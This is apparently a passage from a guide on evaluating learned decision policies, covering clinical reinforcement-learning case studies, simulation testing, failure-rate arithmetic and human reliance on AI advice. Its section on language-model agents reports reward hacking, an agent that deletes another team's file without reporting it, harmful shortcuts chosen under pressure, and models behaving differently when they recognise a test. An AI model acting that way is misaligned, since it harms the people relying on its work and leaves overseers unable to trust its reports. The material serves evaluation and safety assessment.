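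Festor and colleagues' "constraints" were penalties of 30 points for each unsafe choice, a figure they found by trial and error. Banning these choices with a hazard zone would have reduced the count to zero. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, advises against relying on penalties alone for strict clinical exclusions. But a ban would need exceptions. Some patients with brain injuries need high blood pressure, and the doctors who left low pressure untreated often did so in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Some of the choices counted as unsafe may therefore have been reasonable.

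The study also estimated each policy's return, at 99.5 for the original AI, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. If survival and death still scored +100 and −100, a return of 0 would mean that half of the doctors' patients died, and 99.5 would mean that almost none of the original AI's patients would die. In the 2018 data from this database, 18.9% of patients died within 90 days, which would give the doctors a return of about 62 before discounting. Neither estimate is believable, so the small drop from 99.5 to 90 is weak evidence for Festor and colleagues' view that making the AI safer barely reduced its performance.

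The counts of unsafe choices are better evidence because they do not require predicting what would have happened to the patients. But every case came from a patient under the doctors' care, and an AI that had treated the patients from the start would have faced different situations.

### A small gain in stroke treatment

In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026), who works for a medical AI company, tested whether confounding could explain an apparent improvement. The study used a South Korean registry of 129,033 stroke patients from 20 hospitals. Its main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted after national treatment guidelines changed in 2018. The policy chose among six treatments to prevent further clots, once soon after the stroke and again at discharge. The options included aspirin-type drugs or anticoagulants, with or without a statin.

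The reward depended mainly on disability after three months, measured on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death) and divided by 6. Fitted Q evaluation estimated the learned policy's gain over the doctors at +0.0069, with a 95% interval from +0.0001 to +0.014. This gain equals about 0.04 points on the disability scale, where the smallest difference that matters to patients is about 1 point.

The statistical evidence for the gain is also weaker than the interval suggests. The estimate averages 15 training runs that share much of their data, and treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. The gain is not significant under a stricter test that Rhee reports in an appendix. Rhee also calculates that allowing for the shared data widens the interval by about 12%, which is enough to include zero. The usual formula for 15 such runs would more than double the interval's width.

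Importance sampling could not provide a check because the effective sample size was 94 patients, or 0.21% of the total. It was this small partly because the policy often recommended anticoagulants alone, which doctors prescribed to only 2.5% of patients. A doubly robust estimate differed from the fitted Q estimate by 0.055, eight times the gain. The values that the training program assigned to its policies were even less reliable, at 5 to 131 times the fitted Q estimates, and a team that reported them could have announced a major improvement.

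### Did confounding produce the gain?

Rhee trained a separate model to predict each patient's disability from information available before treatment. The new reward was the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. A bad outcome would therefore lower the reward after a mild stroke but hardly affect it after a devastating one.

In principle, this change should not affect the gain. The gain is the difference between how the same patients would do under each policy, so the predictions for those patients cancel out. If the gain shrinks, some of it probably came from differences in how ill the patients were rather than from the policy.

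| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.014 |
| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | +0.006 to +0.014 |
| Three-month disability, minus the prediction | +0.0033 | −0.001 to +0.008 |
| Disability and early worsening, both minus predictions | +0.0025 | −0.002 to +0.007 |
| Disability at one year | +0.0133 | +0.006 to +0.020 |
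| Disability at one year, minus the prediction | −0.0004 | −0.005 to +0.004 |

The three-month results fit this explanation but do not prove it. The interval for the corrected gain of +0.0033 still includes the original +0.0069. Besides changing the prognosis, the correction dropped the standard reward's extra penalty for death and its bonus for a very good recovery, which may account for some of the fall in the gain.

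The one-year comparison, which covers 35,744 patients, is cleaner because the final score, as Rhee defines the two rewards, differs only in whether it subtracts a single average or each patient's own prediction. The whole gain disappears with the individual predictions. Rhee trained a new policy for each reward, so differences between the policies may also have contributed, but confounding is the most likely cause.

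The correction could also have removed some real benefit, since the predictions could include the effects of treatments that doctors choose in predictable ways. Rhee estimates that it could remove at most 27% of any real benefit. If the original +0.0069 had been entirely real, about +0.005 should have remained.

Two analyses without reinforcement learning also found little benefit. In a simple comparison, patients on statins had less disability than those not on them, but the same correction reduced the difference by 75%, to about 0.05 points. No treatment comparison found a significant reduction in further strokes caused by clots. More than 80% of the patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were already receiving anticoagulants, as guidelines advise, so there may have been little left to improve.

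A sensitivity check would not have revealed the problem. The gain of +0.0101 had an E-value of 18, which suggests that only an implausibly strong hidden factor could explain it. But the E-value concerns factors missing from the records, and stroke severity was recorded but apparently not properly adjusted for in the evaluation.

The E-value is also unreliable here because it rises as the estimate becomes more precise, even if the gain stays the same. Rhee had no ratio of death rates to start from and built a substitute by dividing the gain by its standard error. The E-value is 18, 36 or 302, depending on how many of the 15 runs count as independent.

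Rhee proposes a checklist that includes a fitted Q estimate, the effective sample size and a test of the reward like the one above. The 2018 AI Clinician paper reported none of these.

### When the processing of records reverses cause and effect

Jeter and colleagues had also criticised the AI Clinician's four-hour steps. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover with a vasopressor, all within four hours, so the summary shows a normal pressure and a drug that seems unnecessary. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) measured the harm that this kind of summary can do.

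Frost and colleagues started with records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin. Suppose a patient's blood sugar rises sharply at 10:00 and a nurse increases the insulin at 10:14. Analysts are advised to pair the treatment in each block of time with measurements from the previous block, to avoid using information from after the decision. With four-hour blocks, the increase in insulin is paired with normal readings from 4:00 to 8:00. The rise in blood sugar then appears to come after the increase, so insulin seems to raise blood sugar. The team found this reversal in more than 70% of the cases where a high or low reading led to a change in insulin.

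They then ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. American regulators accept the full version of this simulator as a substitute for animal testing. The trial had four stages:

1. A program that was competent but deliberately not the best available stood in for the doctor. It adjusted insulin at random intervals of between 10 minutes and two hours, and its decisions produced the logged data.
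2. Frost and colleagues made four versions of the data: one with the original timing, one that treated every ten minutes as a separate decision, and two that averaged everything into two-hour or four-hour blocks.
3. They trained policies on each version with three algorithms, repeating each combination 50 times.
4. They estimated each policy's return from its own version of the data, and then ran it on six virtual patients it had never met.

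The two algorithms that try to improve on the logged decisions clearly outperformed the stand-in doctor when trained on data with the original timing. When the data were grouped into four-hour blocks, the policies from all three algorithms did worse than the stand-in doctor, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timing.

Evaluation on the logged data did not detect the harm. For policies trained on two-hour or four-hour blocks, fitted Q evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved, because it used the same distorted data as the training. With the original timing, its predictions were fairly accurate. The method can therefore work when the data are faithful, although this test was easier because the stand-in doctor acted only on measurements in the data, which ruled out hidden confounders.

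The harm may be larger or smaller in hospitals, because the intervals between decisions were random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse, and because managing blood sugar is simpler than treating sepsis. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies that learned policies from existing data and found that 43 had resampled the data into regular intervals. They recommend keeping the actual time between decisions and discounting rewards by elapsed time.

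### The evidence ladder

The same review found that only three of the 50 studies had tested a policy prospectively in people. These concerned blood sugar in type 2 diabetes, brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and a digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery. Two others used a simulator, and the remaining 45 used only past records.

Zhao proposes a ladder of six kinds of evidence that a treatment policy needs. Later steps depend on earlier ones and cannot replace them.

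| Step | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the model fit the clinical decision? | Review of the states, actions and rewards by those affected |
| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Checks for confounding, missing data and untried actions |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve the expected outcome? | Several estimators, with intervals and simple alternatives |
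| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? | Subgroups, other rewards, changed conditions |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help in practice? | Silent trials, randomised trials, limited introduction |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Monitoring and repeated review |

The ladder organises evidence, and Zhao does not set pass marks for each step, but it helps to locate the weaknesses in the cases above. The four-hour blocks are a fault in formulation, which no later estimate on the same data can correct. The AI Clinician had an impressive estimate from 128 hospitals, but it was never clear that the records could support the comparison. The stroke policy narrowly passed at the estimation step and failed when Rhee changed the reward.

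### What a prospective trial adds

In a silent trial, the policy runs on live patient data but nobody sees its recommendations. This can show that a laboratory result arrives too late to be useful, or that the policy gives strange advice on night shifts. However, it does not remove confounding, because doctors still choose every treatment.

Randomisation removes the confounding by severity. If a coin toss had decided who received treatment in the invented example, about half of each group would have been severely ill. The expected death rates would then have been 22.5% with treatment and 30% without, and the analyst could have compared them without knowing how ill each patient was.

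A trial also tests the policy together with the people who use it. Doctors may follow a recommendation, change it, ignore it or read it too late, and too many alerts can make them careless. Zhao therefore wants trials to specify when clinicians may override the policy and how the analysis will handle those cases.

Trials are slow and expensive, which partly explains why there are so few. A trial needs about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 18%, and about 900 for the same chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 15%. Its result may also not apply to a hospital with different staff, patients or record-keeping.

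### What past records can still rule out

Researchers could not run trials of this size for every policy that a program produces, so they need a way to discard the bad ones first. Zhao argues that studies of past records can help, because they can identify policies supported by too little data and compare ways of setting up the problem before any patient is at risk. Gottesman and colleagues go further and consider it unethical to leave such data unused if the data could improve care. They compare ignoring the records to telling a doctor never to learn from colleagues.

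The cases above support this, as long as the reason for rejecting a policy is sound. A doctor can read a policy's recommendations and reject the policy if it withholds treatment from the sickest patients. Counting how many patients received each treatment can reveal a policy that relies on rarely used ones. Neither check requires an estimate of survival. Rejecting a policy for its low estimated return is riskier, because anyone relying on the estimator that ranked "never treat" first would have rejected better policies.

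Past records are also more informative about small changes to doctors' practice. Gottesman and colleagues found that even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the full course of treatment for only 167 of their 3,855 patients. They suggest policies that offer several reasonable treatments in each state and let the doctor choose. The treatment of many more patients in the records would then match the policy at least partly.

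## Testing in simulation: robustness, repeatability and undesirable behaviour

Past records can rule out some policies, but they can't show what a policy would do in conditions that nobody recorded. In a simulator, the tester runs the new policy directly and chooses the conditions. The results need no importance weights, but their accuracy depends on how closely the simulator matches the real environment.

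### What a simulator adds and what it assumes

In simulation, a tester can run a policy through a hard winter missing from the logs, count the failures directly and restart after each one. The tester can also run the new and existing policies on the same simulated pipe, with the same random temperatures and pressures, so that much of the random variation cancels out when their returns are compared. If returns have the same standard deviation under both policies, and the two returns from the same pipe have a correlation of 0.8, comparing them in pairs takes a fifth of the episodes that separate runs would need for the same precision.

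All this assumes that the simulator responds to the policy's actions roughly as the real system would. Testers usually check this by running the existing policy in the simulator and comparing the results with the logs. Like fitted Q evaluation, this comparison covers only the states and actions that the existing policy uses. Training in a simulator makes this worse, because a program that maximises its return will favour any action whose benefits the simulator exaggerates. In Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki's simulated pipeline, for example, every coating lasts five years, so no policy is penalised for relying on one that peels early. An approver should ask for a list of such simplifications and for test runs with the most important ones removed.

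### Robustness depends on the set of environments

Applied to a set E of possible environments, Xu and colleagues' worst-case objective is

max over π of min over e in E of J_e(π)

where J_e(π) is the expected return of policy π in environment e. To test a finished policy, only the inner part is necessary, which is the policy's lowest expected return in any environment in the set.

In this invented example, policy A waits until corrosion is deep before coating the pipe, and policy B coats it early. The tester runs each policy with an accurate depth gauge and with one that reads too shallow.

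| | Accurate gauge | Gauge reads too shallow | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 300 | −50 | −50 |
| Policy B | 260 | 220 | 220 |

If the set contains only the accurate gauge, A is better by 40 points. If it contains both gauges, B is better by 270.

Adding environments to the set can make the test less useful. If the set includes an earthquake that destroys the pipe whatever the policy does, every policy has the same worst case and the test can't distinguish between them. Comparing worst cases also leaves out how likely each environment is. Policy A has the higher average return as long as the gauge is faulty in fewer than about 13% of episodes, so an owner who replaces gauges often might reasonably choose it. The approver should agree on the set with the engineers before anyone sees the results.

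Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study a narrower kind of disturbance. Every measurement the policy receives may be wrong by up to a fixed amount, and an adversary picks the most damaging errors. They look for the policy with the highest ordinary return among those whose worst-case return is at least d, a minimum set by the user. This minimum is the pass mark that Xu and colleagues' formula lacks.

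Because the worst case is hard to calculate, they limit the possible loss with a bound:

ordinary return − worst-case return ≤ (2R / (1 − γ)²) × average shift

Here R is the largest possible size of a single reward and γ is the discount factor. The shift is the share of probability that the errors move from some actions to others. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 20,000. An average shift of 1% gives a bound of 200, although the return cannot exceed 100, so an approver can't use the bound as a certificate, though it can still guide training.

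Testers therefore also measure robustness by attacking the policy in the simulator. If an attack lowers the return to 150, the worst case is 150 or lower. Even if every attack tried fails, a better one might succeed, so Andam and colleagues test their policies against a large and varied set of attackers.

### Keeping some environments for testing

A policy can do well in training by adapting to the quirks of its training environments. The generalization gap is its average return in those environments minus its average return in new ones. The pipeline's final runs used the same simulator that produced its logs, so they could not show such a gap. Frost and colleagues, by contrast, tested their insulin policies on virtual patients that were not in the training data.

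The choice of test environments determines what a test measures. Suppose the simulated pipes carry gas of varying acidity. If the tester sets aside a random fifth of the pipes for testing, the policy will face conditions much like those it trained on. Setting aside all the pipes with the most acidic gas instead tests whether the policy can cope with conditions outside its training range, which an owner needs to know before using it on new gas fields.

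The number of environments matters more here than the number of episodes. Running a thousand episodes on each of five pipes still tests the policy on only five pipes. Even if a policy succeeds in all 20 randomly chosen test environments, it could still fail in up to 14% of all environments, at the 95% confidence level.

Test environments also stop being new once a team starts adjusting the policy to them. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of learned simulators, used 40 artificial worlds to settle its procedure, 80 to audit it and another 240 for the final evaluation.

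### Repeatability

The same training program can produce a good policy on one run and a bad one on the next, because it starts from random settings and learns from random events. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed measures for three sources of variation. For each, they used the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the results) to measure the typical spread and CVaR (the average of the worst results) to measure the bad cases.

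| Source of variation | Typical spread | Bad cases |
|---|---|---|
| Over time, within a training run | Changes in return from one point to the next | Sudden drops, and drops from the best level so far |
| Between training runs | Returns of different runs at the same stage | The worst runs |
| Between episodes of a finished policy | Returns of different episodes | The worst episodes |

An approver needs both columns. Suppose ten training runs produce policies with returns of −60, 180, 185, 190, 190, 195, 195, 200, 200 and 205. The interquartile range is about 12, which suggests a very repeatable method, but the worst tenth averages −60.

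Variation between episodes matters most if the owner will install one finished policy and leave it unchanged. If the owner plans to retrain the policy every year, variation between training runs becomes important, because each retraining could produce another result like the −60. Variation over time is a serious concern for a system that keeps learning in service, because people will be relying on it when its performance drops.

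Researchers still differ widely in how often they repeat their tests. Galesloot and colleagues ran 1,000 repetitions, while Zhu and colleagues used only three random seeds for one of their tests. In that test, the standard deviation of the accuracy was 0.41 percentage points for one of the two agents, but with only three results, the true standard deviation could be more than 2.5 points. Summaries can also hide bad runs, as Feigenbaum and colleagues' Atari score does.

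### The arithmetic of rare failures

If a policy fails with probability p in each episode, the chance of n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 clean runs. For the pipeline, that is about 900,000 years of operation, so only a simulator could provide them.

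A policy that just meets the requirement will probably not pass. Even a policy with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half of what the owner allows, has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 runs. To have a 90% chance of completing the test without a failure, a policy would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 284,000. The tester can allow for one failure by planning from the start to do about 47,400 runs. But if the team changes the policy after a failure, the count has to start again.

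Testers need fewer runs if they know which conditions cause failures. Suppose that a policy fails only in very hard winters, and that 1% of episodes contain one. The tester needs to show that the policy fails in fewer than 1% of the episodes with a very hard winter, which takes 299 runs without a failure instead of 30,000. The saving depends entirely on the assumption that the policy doesn't fail in other episodes.

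The limit also applies only to the simulator. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator lacks some fault that would burst 5% of real pipes. That possibility alone adds 1 in 2,000 to the expected failure rate, five times the figure that the 30,000 runs were meant to establish. After a certain number of runs, checking the simulator is more useful than running it again.

### When the simulator is learned from data

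Engineers built the pipeline simulator from physical equations. Where no such equations are available, a program can learn a world model from past examples to predict the result of each action. An agent can use this model to predict results before acting, and testers can use it as a simulator. If the agent does badly, the cause may be either the model's predictions or the way the agent chooses actions.

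Zhu and colleagues separate the two by asking what the same agent would have done with a perfect model:

lost return = [J* − J(π°)] + [J(π°) − J(π̂)]

J* is the best achievable return. The agent chooses policy π̂ when it uses the learned model, and would choose π° if it used the true world instead. The first bracket is the agent's share of the loss and the second is the model's. If J* is 100, π° returns 90 and π̂ returns 70, the agent accounts for 10 points of the loss and the model for 20. The model's share can be negative, because a wrong prediction sometimes leads a poor agent to a better action.

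They prove that no number of ordinary runs can reveal these shares. For example, an agent that compares only immediate rewards might always pick a familiar action that yields 10, because its model predicts that the alternative yields nothing. If the alternative would actually yield 30 at once, the mistake comes from the model's wrong prediction. If it would yield nothing now and 30 next month, the model's prediction for this month is correct, and the agent would make the same mistake with a perfect model. The agent never tries the alternative, so the records are identical in both cases.

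Attribution therefore requires testing the missing action. The researchers built 400 pairs of cases that differed only in one unobserved action. Attribution was correct 50.25% of the time without extra evidence, as expected from guessing, and every time with targeted tests.

For deciding when to use the model, they propose a rule that resembles the deployment rules for whole policies. The agent follows the model's suggestion only if

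predicted advantage − possible model error − possible estimation error > 0

If the model predicts a gain of 12 points, but the model could be wrong by 7 and the estimate by 2, the agent accepts the model's suggestion because the gain exceeds the combined possible error of 9. If the model could be wrong by 11, the combined error is 13, so the agent keeps its usual action and the case goes on a list for further testing. A model's overall accuracy can't replace this comparison, because a tiny error can reverse the order of two nearly equal actions, while a large error may affect neither. Over 11,520 decisions in small artificial worlds, the rule reduced harmful uses of the model from 5.10% to 0.30%.

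The second experiment used language-model agents that had to call software tools correctly. A world model generated a proposed revision of each call, and the experiment compared different rules for whether to accept it. The table shows the average success rate on three benchmarks.

| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the world model | 63% | 74% |
| Always accept its revision | 51% | 51% |
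| Best competing rule | 80% | 81% |
| Dual-Frontier | 92% | 92% |

Always trusting the model was worse than having no model, although many of its suggestions were good. The rule's error limits came from calibration cases and hold only for new cases of the same kind. As with Haroon and Fleming's certificates, the limits also apply to all cases, including those the rule rejects, so the share of harmful revisions among those it accepts could be much higher than the limits suggest.

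Strict guarantees for a world model need a lot of data. In a world with 16 states, four actions, four steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's formula requires about 5,700 trials of every action in every state, or about 362,000 in total, to certify a gain of 1 point with 95% confidence. This holds even if the learned model is perfect. Guarantees are harder still for long episodes because errors accumulate. Over 360 steps with the same rewards, if a model misplaces 0.1% of the probability at each step, its estimate of the return could be off by up to 65 points out of 360, and at 1% the bound on the error exceeds the full 360 points.

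### Language-model agents that cheat

Language-model agents carry out tasks with tools such as a file system or a web browser. Their training includes reinforcement learning, often with a reward for passing an automatic check. An agent can learn to pass the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki's first condition forbids this kind of behaviour, in which an agent achieves a better return by undesirable means. Some older tests can be reused for language-model agents. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts a set of grid puzzles, originally designed to expose unsafe reinforcement-learning agents, by turning them into text.

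The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, compares 20 models on how often they cheat in ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios across 11 environments, and the testers run each variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

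Differences this large are useful to someone choosing between models, but small ones are not. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test barely separates it from Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. The results for individual environments are more informative than the ranking, because the average doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. A model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4%, as does a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. An owner could keep the first model away from one type of task, but would have to watch the second all the time.

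Cheating is hard to count. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspectors and language-model judges can both be unreliable, and instead builds loopholes into the tasks so that an agent's use of them can be detected automatically. Asking the agent doesn't work well either. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models described their own attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time.

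### What a cheating rate shows about other situations

Gray Swan's researchers wrote the 25 scenarios, so the scenarios are not a random sample of the work that agents do. Even if they were, a model that never cheated in them could still cheat in up to 11% of all types of situation, by the arithmetic above. More runs of the same scenarios would not reduce that figure.

Other tests give quite different rates for the same model. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs but scored 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Both figures are valid because each describes the model's behaviour when given a particular set of opportunities to cheat.

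Small changes to a test can matter even more. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes an experiment in which the safe way of doing a task kept failing while a harmful shortcut worked. Without pressure, OpenAI's o3 was the safest model tested, choosing the harmful option in 2.2% of cases. This rose to 10.5% under the greatest pressure, and to 40.3% when the harmful tool also had an innocent-sounding name. An approver who had seen only the 2.2% figure would have badly underestimated how often o3 chose the harmful option under pressure. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to names.

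A language model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, which a pipeline policy with only three measurements as input could hardly do. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% may therefore be lower than its rate in real work, though the score doesn't show by how much. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops models from learning the answers in training, but they can still notice that a task looks artificial.

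High cheating rates are easier to interpret than low ones. A model that cheats in most of 25 ordinary-looking tasks is a poor choice for unsupervised work, however it behaves on other tasks. When the rate is low, the number of opportunities also matters. An agent with a 0.8% probability of cheating at each opportunity has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 situations that resemble the test scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as recommending a rate "very close to 0%" for this reason.

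A company can get more relevant evidence by basing test scenarios on its own work and keeping them private. For example, it could give the agent a copy of its file store with too little space to finish a job, and see whether the agent deletes other teams' files or asks for help.

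## Testing with people, building a safety case and monitoring use

Simulated tests usually assume that the policy's choices are always carried out. In a hospital or a pipeline company, a person often sees the choice first and may overrule it, so the outcome also depends on which recommendations people overrule. The approver therefore has to test the policy together with its users, explain in a single argument why the combination is acceptable, and keep checking it once it is in use.

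### Trust and reliance

Reliance is acting on advice, while trust is an attitude to its source, so an engineer may have to rely on a system she distrusts. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, separates trust from the behaviour that results from it, and calls any feature of a system that raises or lowers trust an assurance. By that definition, a polished display is an assurance even though it doesn't make trust warranted.

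Over-trust is trusting a system more than it deserves, and under-trust is trusting it less than it deserves. Over-trust can lead people to accept wrong advice (over-reliance), and under-trust can lead them to reject right advice (under-reliance). *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces both problems to the 1980s, when users of early decision aids followed advice that was clearly wrong and some operators contributed to accidents by ignoring their control systems.

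Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance. Sixteen measured the accuracy of people's final decisions, and eight measured how often people agreed with the AI. Neither figure shows whether people can tell good advice from bad. Two better measures compare each person's decision before and after the advice:

relative AI reliance = wrong decisions corrected after right advice / all cases where the person was wrong and the advice right

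relative self-reliance = right decisions kept despite wrong advice / all cases where the person was right and the advice wrong

In this invented example, two teams of engineers each make 100 maintenance decisions.

| First decision and advice | Cases | Team A right in the end | Team B right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Engineer wrong, advice right | 20 | 15 | 10 |
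| Engineer right, advice wrong | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 100 | 84 | 84 |

Both teams improve from 75 right decisions to 84. But team A has a relative AI reliance of 75% and a relative self-reliance of only 40%, while team B has 50% and 90%. If following wrong advice could leave a badly corroded pipe alone, team B is safer. Following every recommendation would give 85 right decisions, so an approver who looked only at accuracy might remove the engineers.

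Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so their results may not apply to experienced engineers or doctors. Twenty also asked people to decide before seeing the advice, which both measures require. This may make people more careful than they will be in real use, where the advice often appears immediately. According to Raees and Papangelis, methods that force people to think before accepting advice were among the few that improved reliance. Showing people the AI's uncertainty made no difference.

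### Unsafe advice in a simulated intensive care unit

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested experts in a realistic setting. Their team included the lead author of the AI Clinician paper. They put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, and for each one went through the same steps:

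1. Examine the patient and choose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour.
2. See the AI's recommended doses, with four kinds of explanation.
3. Choose the doses again.
4. Say whether to stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to give it automatically.

Four of the six recommendations were safe, and the other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The researchers wrote all six, so the experiment tested the doctors and not a learned policy.

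The doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations (95% interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The paper's abstract gives a rejection rate of 92% for unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes cases where the doctor only asked for a senior opinion. A senior doctor would probably have stopped the treatment in those cases, but the experiment did not test this, so an approver should use 83%.

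A third of the recommendations were unsafe, far more than anyone would accept from a real system. If only 10 in 1,000 were unsafe and the doctors stopped the same shares of safe and unsafe advice, they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe recommendations and 287 of the 990 safe ones, so 97% of their interventions would block safe advice. Not all of those would be mistakes, since doctors disagree about the right doses in sepsis. Doctors who rarely see unsafe advice may also become less watchful.

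Stopping a recommendation does not mean ignoring it. For doses, researchers can measure influence as the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people move towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

A doctor who starts at a dose of 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and settles on 0.18 has moved a fifth of the way towards the recommendation, which gives a weight of 0.2. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in this weight between safe and unsafe advice. But the unsafe recommendations were more extreme, so they moved the average vasopressor dose by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 for safe ones. The most influenced doctors tended to ask for a second opinion, which would limit the harm, but measuring only the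 stopping rate would have missed the shift.

Colleagues can also weaken a doctor's judgement. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse tried three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe treatment to allowing it. With so few cases, the true rate could be from under 1% to about 18%.

The explanations did not clearly help. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), the same team analysed the gaze of 19 of the doctors. The doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, but most of the extra attention went to the recommended doses. The sample was too small to rule out some increase in attention to the explanations. The doctors' usefulness ratings did not match how much they had looked at each explanation. They rated a display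 of similar past cases lowest, although it attracted the most attention for its size on the screen. An approver should therefore not rely on staff saying that explanations help them.

The 83% may be higher than a hospital could expect. The doctors had no time pressure, the errors were extreme, and the researchers had told them that nobody had tested the system on live patients. But the doctors could not watch a patient over several hours, which might have helped them notice a mistake. An approver could run a similar test with the policy's own worst recommendations, a realistic workload and the staff who will use the policy.

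### What trust questionnaires measure

Questionnaires cost less than simulated wards, and researchers who study trust in AI mostly use them. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) checked the most popular one, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. The questionnaire has seven items about trust and five about distrust, and many researchers reverse-score the distrust items and average all twelve into one score.

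The study had 1,485 participants. Each watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. In each pair, one system worked well and the other failed badly. The failing chatbot said the sky is brown, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Questionnaire scores clearly distinguished the good systems from the bad ones. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 4.6 for the good chatbot and 2.0 for the bad one.

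A single score did not fit the answers well. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, although one of the three main measures of fit was still outside the recommended range. The two scores had a correlation of −0.70, whereas the questionnaire's inventors had found about −0.95 and concluded that distrust was simply the opposite of trust.

The difference matters when the results go to an approver. Suppose an experienced engineer relies on the policy for ordinary pipes but checks it closely on coated ones, so she scores 5 for trust and 5 for distrust. A newcomer with no strong opinion scores 3 for trust and 2.2 for distrust. Both have a combined score of 4.2, so an approver who sees only that score can't tell them apart. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two averages separately.

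They acknowledge that the two scores may instead reflect the wording of the questionnaire, because all the distrust items are negative and people sometimes misread negatively worded items. The participants only watched videos and never had to decide whether to follow advice. The study therefore supports using the questionnaire to measure attitudes, but it does not show that the scores predict reliance.

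### When people can refuse the policy

Some policies make decisions about the public, who may refuse to cooperate. An estimated return that ignores refusals then describes something that will never happen. Balepur, Pei and Sundaram (2025), in *Do You Trust the Process?*, modelled this with a simulated aid organisation that distributes a resource, such as solar panels, to 15 households over 25 rounds. Each household accepts with a probability equal to its trust in the organisation. After each round, its trust changes:

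new trust = 0.5 × old trust + 0.5 × (0.8 × benefit + 0.2 × fairness)

Benefit is the average quality of what the household has received, and fairness measures how equally the household and its neighbours have benefited. All of these run from 0 to 1.

Balepur and colleagues compared three learning programs. One ignored trust, one knew every household's starting trust, and one learned it by observing who accepted and who refused. The organisation's reward depended on both serving households and saving resources. When the two counted equally and initial trust was fairly low, knowing the trust values helped the organisation but reduced fairness and trust. The researchers suspect that the program stopped serving households that were likely to refuse.

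When the program had to learn the trust values, the results were fairer and households ended with more trust in most settings, but the organisation usually did worse by its own measure. Balepur and colleagues think the learned estimates led to less extreme policies because they were more cautious.

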